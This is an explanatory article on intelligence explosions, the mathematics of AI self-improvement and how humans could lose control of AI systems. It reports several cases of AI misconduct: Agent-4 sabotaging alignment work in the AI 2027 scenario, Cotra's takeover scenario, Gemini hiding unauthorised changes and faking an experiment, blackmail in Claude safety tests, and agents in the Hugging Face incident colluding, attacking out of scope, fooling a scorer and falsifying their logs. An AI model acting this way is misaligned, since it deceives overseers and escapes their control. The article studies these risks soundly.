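# Whether humans could control an intelligence explosion, and who would gain if they did

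## What an intelligence explosion is and what controlling one would mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that do the research needed to build better ones. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, and it has become a practical matter now that the leading AI companies are trying to automate their own research. One worry is that people might lose the ability to direct the process, and AI systems could then end up deciding what happens to everyone. Another is that some people might keep that ability and, within years, gain more power over everyone else than any ruler or company has had before. The second worry arises once somebody has solved the first problem, so it matters both what "control" means and who has it.

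### Good's argument and its proviso

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (Good 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

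Writers who quote the passage tend to drop the proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, quotes Good without it. The proviso contains most of the difficulty, because Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it. The machine would therefore have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so.

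The argument also has a weak step, from "could design better machines" to "explosion". A machine might be able to improve its own design but need ten years to do it, or each improvement might be harder than the last. Good had considered something like this a few years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Science would then advance far faster than ever before. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there is none, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

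### The modern definition and the three feedback loops

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that squeezes years of advances into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Good began with a machine better than any person at everything. This newer definition is based on speed, so the systems that set off the explosion need only be good enough at AI research and numerous enough.

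An intelligence explosion is different from superintelligence, which means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An explosion might or might not reach that level of ability, and researchers could also reach it slowly, over decades, without an explosion.

AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the enlarged workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI systems design better successors that then design better successors of their own. Engineers have long used computer chips to design better chips, but Chan and colleagues see the novelty in how much of the work AI would take over, because the more tasks it does in place of people, the more of the research process each advance speeds up. Several things slow the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data,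 some tasks are hard to automate, and long training runs cannot be hurried. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome these frictions but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI can feed back into its own development. They differ in how soon AI could close them and how long each cycle takes.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each turn | Who would hold power if the explosion needed this loop |
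|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new leading model; less for later adjustments | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the United States |
| Chip design | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | Those owners plus the chip supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
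| Chip production | All labour from mining raw materials to running chip factories | Years to build a new factory | A much wider industrial base, with China and the Gulf states more likely to take part |

The loops would probably start in that order and then run at the same time. Software would probably come first because it is entirely digital, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, while chip production needs capable robots. If better algorithms, data and code are enough to cause an intelligence explosion on a roughly fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. If they are not enough, a slower explosion could still happen once AI also improves chips or builds them.

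This affects control as well as speed. A software explosion could happen inside one company, on machines it already has. An explosion that needs new factories also needs land, ore, electricity and the consent of several governments, and people outside the company can bargain over each of these or refuse to provide it.

### What it would mean to control one

*Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) reviews the evidence for three claims: that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that it then has a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Its recommendations aim to make a controlled explosion more likely.

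In this contrast, Muehlhauser and Salamon treat humanity as a single party that stands to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and to gain from a controlled one. That is reasonable for the uncontrolled case, since AI systems that nobody directs are a threat to everybody. But humanity as a whole has no means of giving orders to an AI system. In the controlled case, a chief executive, a president, a committee or an elected parliament would give them. What everyone else receives depends on which of these it is, and Muehlhauser and Salamon do not specify that.

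More exactly, an intelligence explosion is controlled if identifiable people can still set its pace, set the goals of new systems, decide what those systems do, and stop the process. It becomes uncontrolled when no person or institution can do these things any longer. The controllers are the people who actually direct the most capable systems, whatever their titles.

Controlling an intelligence explosion could mean controlling its pace, the machines' goals or how people use them, and early writers each focused on a different one. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that machines would at some stage "take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He also considered whether people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*), which is a crude way to control the pace. Chan and colleagues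 list gentler ways, such as limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or having the option to pause particular research jobs in a data centre.

The idea of controlling machines' goals also goes back to Good, who was writing by 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. The designers' intentions need not be kind or even legal. With perfect alignment, a dictator's engineers could build a system that carries out the dictator's wishes.

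As for control over how such a machine is used, Good wrote in 1962 that there should sooner or later be a single machine "under the control of the United Nations". His reason was that rival machines might come into conflict, not that their owners might abuse them. Still, his proposal names a controller, which Muehlhauser and Salamon's contrast does not.

A group can have one kind of control and lack another. Suppose a company runs a chain of AI systems in one data centre, where each system designs the next, and the government has the legal power and the physical means to cut off the electricity. The government controls the pace, but not the goals or the use, because the company's engineers choose what to train for and the company decides who may run the systems and for what.

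Now suppose the engineers' alignment methods fail and nobody notices. The government still has its switch and the company still assigns the work, but no human controls the goals of the systems that are designing their successors. The switch helps little if officials see no reason to use it. If a foreign competitor is two months behind, the government also has less control over the pace, because the explosion would continue elsewhere even if it halted this project.

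### Four outcomes

Once control has to belong to somebody, the choice between a controlled and an uncontrolled explosion becomes a choice among four outcomes:

- No explosion. AI keeps improving, perhaps quickly, but its contribution to research never compresses years of progress into months.
- No human in control. AI systems set the course. If they gain power that humans cannot take back, this is an AI takeover.
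- A narrow group in control. A few people direct the most capable systems and the rest cannot overrule or remove them. If they use AI to gain power that others cannot take back, this is a human takeover.
- Broadly shared control. The people who direct the systems answer to a wide public, or many independent groups hold comparable systems.

Some writers expect no intelligence explosion, which would give people more time. *The intelligence explosion revisited* separates intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts. Human techne has grown enormously while human intelligence has hardly changed, and techne also varies more from person to person. The paper argues that if machines overtake people in techne, they will probably do so over a prolonged period, and that human organisations could control them.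 This argument concerns the speed of the change and leaves open who would run those organisations. A company or a state could still accumulate a great deal of power through AI that improves steadily.

Whether control is narrow or shared is a matter of degree. Control by ten people whom a parliament can dismiss is closer to shared control than control by a thousand people whom nobody can dismiss. Control can also become narrower or more widely shared later, until one side has a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

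### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail how an explosion could end with either no human or a narrow group in control. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings that depend on a single vote.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has built Agent-4 by September 2027. The system is better at AI research than any human and runs in 300,000 copies. Its training rewarded success at tasks, but honesty only where the trainers could check it. Agent-4 ends up misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. An older model that monitors Agent-4 detects that its performance on some alignment tasks improves when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been putting some of its effort into sabotage. The evidence remains circumstantial. After a whistleblower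 leaks it, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 earns officials' trust with excellent advice. By the middle of 2028 it runs nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for major decisions but almost always gets it. A peace treaty with China then replaces both countries' systems with a joint successor that inherits the misaligned AIs' aims. In 2030 this successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

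For most of that story, an outside observer would have seen a narrow group in charge, with a committee that met and approved things. The humans lost control of the goals first but kept formal control of the other two for more than a year, so the observer could not have detected the change from a list of who signs what.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate, questions isolated copies separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts Agent-4 down. It then trains a weaker model, Safer-1, that has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its overseers can control it for a time because they can see any plot in its written reasoning. Later versions are aligned, at least in the story.

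That success raises the other problem, which is whose orders the AI should follow. In the scenario, the President has meanwhile forced the trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. An enlarged committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, must approve every change to the document that sets the AI's goals. To stop members from using the superintelligent AI to plot against one another, each can read the logs of every other member's conversations with it.

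The committee has much less control over the pace. The President decides to out-compete China rather than make a deal, and when superintelligence arrives in April 2028, some researchers beg for more time and do not get it. By then, AI systems have written most of the safety tests the humans rely on. In the election that November, the committee keeps the AI's help roughly even between the parties, mainly because enough of its members vote to do so. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly give up its power to Congress and eventually the public, or use the AI to end democracy and keep that power indefinitely.

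*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence that either of its endings will happen. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which helps make it plausible, but there is no track record for predicting events without precedent. Its slowdown ending was based on what would most likely leave humans in control, so it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. *AI 2027* also calls that ending's technical assumptions optimistic and does not recommend it. A November 2025 note explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for human-level AI when the scenario was published, and that their median estimates were later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported Kokotajlo's subsequent view that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario.

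The same team has since described, and this time recommended, a future closer to broadly shared control. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that under the plan, companies in several countries would scale up slowly within the agreement. Plan A reaches shared control by preventing the explosion, and leaves open whether a broad public could steer one that had already begun.

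## How fast AI could speed up its own development, and how little time that leaves

The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide what to do about Agent-4 with a competitor two months behind. People controlling a real AI might have anywhere from weeks to years to make such a decision, depending on how much AI research machines already do and whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

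### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% or less about half a year earlier. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human in the loop. "Leading" is one level below the top and means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Mint reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives 1% in March, as do Chan and colleagues.

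The 26% is a share of work and doesn't measure speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell which tasks people still do. If those tasks delay everything else, AI could do a large share of the work without speeding it up much.

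The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

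Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Progress had also sped up once before, when AI was doing little of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were on the rise. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to that reasoning, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

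Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of its strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR infers from this that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. Eight times the code therefore seems to have produced roughly twice the progress, and whatever limited the gain could also prevent an intelligence explosion.

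### Twenty million researchers

People still run the process that METR measured. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the workforce would become if AI could do the research at expert level. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

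10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or about 20 million researcher-equivalents. The tokens needed for a day's work could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

This assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, including what now serves customers. For comparison, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Also, 20 million automated researchers would not achieve 20 million times as much as one, because many would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same machines to run their experiments.

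### When progress feeds on itself

A larger workforce could speed up research once and leave it at the new pace. In an explosion the pace keeps rising. Chan and colleagues test for this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

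Once AI does all the research, labour depends on the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E gives, apart from a constant,

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) and rises with A if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, each improvement adds more research labour than is needed to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress accelerates. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, it falls.

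The step from A to E is the weak one. It works well for software that makes AI cheaper to run. But some software gains instead let developers train a smarter system, and the step then depends on the assumption that a smarter system counts as proportionally more researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

Their values for r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which no explosion would happen. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but is far from establishing it.

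### How long people would have

λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three subfields. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine, for a total of about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

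Suppose that a company's board or a government agency needs one month to review a new system before developers may use it to build the next. Its month would cover more and more progress:

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation when it ends | Doublings that fit into a one-month review at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14 | 0.7 |
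| 7th | 0.9 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17 | 2 |

At the start, the review takes less than a quarter of the time the software takes to double. By the ninth doubling, the software would double about twice during the review, unless the developers waited for it to finish. The warning would also come late, because nearly seven of the doublings happen in the second half of the 17 months, compared with more than two in the first half.

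A month is quick for a serious review. METR's took 11 weeks, which is over half the length of the first doubling and five times that of the ninth. In roughly the same period, Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models, according to The Indian Express. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15, almost four months earlier, had already crossed its early warning threshold. In the meantime, Anthropic had published a risk report that METR thought understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

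The 17 months start at full automation, which has not happened. Chan and colleagues tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will handle AI research projects that last months. They extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. But the longest tasks in METR's benchmark take humans only 16 hours, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, so the forecast goes far beyond what METR has measured.

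The total also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both use versions of the equation in which λ cannot exceed 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the one before and the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. On the other hand, the calculation could overestimate the time, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of automated researchers begin work.

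### What could slow it down

The equation already includes diminishing returns, but the estimates of r may understate them because they come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some software improvements pay off only at large scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700 and everything else a factor of about 2.6. If that is right, software would improve much more slowly on a fixed stock of chips than it has in the past. Most estimates of r also err in the other direction, because they leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and these have become important.

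There is more dispute about whether a shortage of computing power would stop a software explosion. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips allows only so many tests. Work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which Chan and colleagues discuss, suggests that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone would not help, because they make the experiments and the large runs more efficient by the same proportion.

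Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small tests may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might improve these predictions. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident. Its forecast is also for a company that can still add chips, so it is weak evidence about one that can't.

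Some research tasks may also resist automation. In the equation, enough weak researchers can substitute for a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

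An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people hold up progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. The share of tasks left to people has to shrink fast enough, but it never has to reach zero.

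Each kind of progress has its own version of r, which must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, and gets 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. Part of this progress comes from growing computing power, which can't be assumed in a software explosion. After removing that part and adjusting for how far tasks can substitute for one another, Tadepalli gets an r of 3.45.

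Both numbers are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support a precise figure. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

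Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the 49% figure doesn't account for that possible bottleneck. The model can also represent AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency. Such AI could make an explosion more likely, and there are early signs of this ability. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

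Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the worked example, each doubling from the third onward takes less than three months. For the example to hold, either every new model would have to bring more than one doubling, or much of the gain would have to come from adjusting existing models. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far such adjustments could go.

Ord's analysis shows why this delay matters. The equation treats improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant, so with the example's numbers, infinitely many doublings would happen within about 19 months. Real AI systems improve in steps, and Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can then grow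 extremely fast but cannot become infinite. Infinite growth would require generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that their total is finite, as when each is half as long as the last.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink that far. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such a quick loop changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so its gains would probably run out soon. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a new way of printing chips can take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once generation times stop falling, and finally level off near some limit. The steady rate could still be much too fast for a committee to keep up with, and Ord's mathematics does not determine what it would be.

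### Which result would make control easiest

If r is below 1, progress would fade without anyone having to stop it. But researchers can't observe r directly. They estimate it from years of past data, and a new kind of AI system could change it before they noticed, so people could not safely plan around it. Tadepalli's result is easier to act on because efficiency is only just above the threshold, and lowering its returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. But the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the reduction needed in reality might be far larger, or none might be needed. Efficiency gains are also mostly ideas and code, which are easy to hide.

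A long minimum generation time would give reviewers regular points at which to step in, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report theirs. But if each generation brings several doublings, reviewers face larger jumps and lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of systems in between.

Human control would be easiest if the computing power needed for experiments turned out to grow in proportion to that used in the largest training runs. A software explosion would then be impossible on a fixed stock of chips. Faster progress would require more chips, which are slow to add and far easier for outsiders to count than ideas. A one-month review would still be short compared with the process under review, and a government with authority over data centres could slow progress without understanding the algorithms. These advantages would help humans control the pace of progress but not the systems'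 goals.

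## How humans could lose control while AI builds its successors

People can lose control of an AI system's goals while they still approve its budget and control its power switch. In a company that automates its own research, the loss of control would probably begin with a sensible decision to let AI do the work it does better than the staff.

### From doing the research to approving it

Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. The opportunities would probably go first, because someone who sets a task and reads the result doesn't see the steps in between. Expertise would fade more slowly, as experienced researchers stop practising and new ones never learn by doing. Even if a company required a person to approve every stage, it might have nobody who could tell a good training plan from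 a bad one.

The work may also become too complex for people to check. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). People would then depend on AI to check the work of other AI. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

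An investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 gives some idea of what such oversight is like. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site studying how OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on computers by themselves) had attacked another company. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. No person could read all that in the time available, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check properly.

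GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found mistakes in its analysis that they had overlooked for some time, and thought the analysis was too charitable to the agents. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have. They also say the investigation would have been infeasible without the model. If three specialists with good access had this much trouble with one week of events, a company board would have more trouble reviewing months of automated research.

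### When a system shapes its successor

An AI system that does most of the research would choose training data, write tests and judge the results. If the system is misaligned, it could use that work to pass on its own goals, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the development of successors. Those goals could remain after the company retires the original model, and the successor may be better at hiding them.

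The closest evidence comes from simulations. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) describes a study that put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated research setting. The model made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and hid them in 11. In one run it altered files so that an experiment appeared to work, although it had never applied the change being tested. A system could fake an experiment in this way to make an unfinished safety fix look finished. The researchers warn that 20 runs per model, in scenarios they selected to find failures, cannot support a general ranking of models. The result also doesn't show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary work.

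In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, describes how this could lead to a takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents secretly keep themselves running on the company's own machines. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, try to align those models with the group's interests, and weaken the systems that should detect them. Meanwhile the company hands over more of its work, until the group controls the development of future AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the secret deployment by about February 2027, and considers the later steps plausible but does not forecast them.

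### Training that rewards looking good

Developers train models partly by rewarding results that score well. If the grader can't tell honest work from work that only looks honest, training rewards both equally. And if a model loses points when the grader catches it cheating, it can improve its score either by cheating less or by avoiding detection.

Christiano believes recent evidence shows that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A developer that counts only the cheating it catches would see the number fall either way, and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

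Good results on a safety test can be ambiguous for the same reason. Exame describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company and given few alternatives, tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that several later models, after changes to their training, never attempted blackmail in the original test. It added that the models' prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results. The later models could therefore have scored zero because they behave better or because they recognised the test.

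Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment differs from most engineering, where people usually learn from failures they can see. A capable AI system that recognises its own misalignment could hide it until it no longer needs to, so developers might get no useful warning.

### The cost of stopping to look

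Finding a hidden fault takes time, and a developer that takes that time can lose ground to competitors. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In a letter reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic has also dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

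A developer that waits in order to guard against a possible fault is certain to lose some of its lead, even if the fault doesn't exist. A rival that doesn't look for faults loses nothing unless something goes wrong. Christiano describes another risk of waiting in the interview that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He says that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, somebody might well steal it, because the leading companies' security is too weak.

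### How errors add up over ten generations

Each of these problems may be small in any one generation of AI. Suppose each generation designs the next and has the intended goals with probability *p* if its predecessor had them. The chance that the tenth generation still has them is then *p*¹⁰. The table shows this result for two values of *p*, followed by some variations. All the results are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p*.

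| Assumption | Chance that the tenth generation has the intended goals |
|---|---|
| Each generation keeps them with probability 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Each generation keeps them with probability 0.95 | 0.60 |
| The probability starts at 0.99 and falls by 0.01 each time | 0.57 |
| 0.95, but people repair four in five failures before the next generation | 0.90 |
| The same, but repairs stop after the fifth generation | 0.74 |
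| 0.95 that one alignment method works every time; otherwise it fails | 0.95 |

Simple multiplication assumes that failures are independent and equally likely in each generation. But developers would probably align all ten generations with similar methods and check them with similar tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that shared models and infrastructure can make failures correlated. Correlation can improve the odds, as the last row shows, because a method that works once will probably work again. But if the method fails, it may fail in every generation, and there may be no aligned system left to detect the problem. The odds could also worsen as systems become harder to check, which is why the third row starts higher than the second but ends lower.

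Repairs make a large difference. If each generation has a 5% chance of losing the intended goals and people catch four-fifths of the failures in time, the risk falls to 1% per generation, and the chance of keeping those goals through ten generations rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Suppose instead that people miss the failures at first but have an even chance of restoring the intended goals in each later generation. The probability that a generation has the intended goals then settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91, however many generations follow. An imperfect alignment method can therefore work for a long time if people can still find and undo mistakes. They are most likely to lose that ability when they no longer understand the research and the system has a reason to hide its faults.

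### The Hugging Face incident

The attack that Wijk and colleagues investigated is the best-documented case so far of AI agents acting together against their developer's rules. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI said it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' true abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

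ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon found a way to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them. They therefore put much of their effort into fooling the scorer.

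About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly took part, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. Wijk and colleagues found only falsifications that were small tests, but they could not rule out larger ones, which would have been harder to detect.

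Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress gives a mundane explanation in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*: researchers gave the models roughly 200 impossible tasks, and the agents got around the rules instead of failing gracefully. That explains why they cheated, but it explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this might come from training, since the models had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate.

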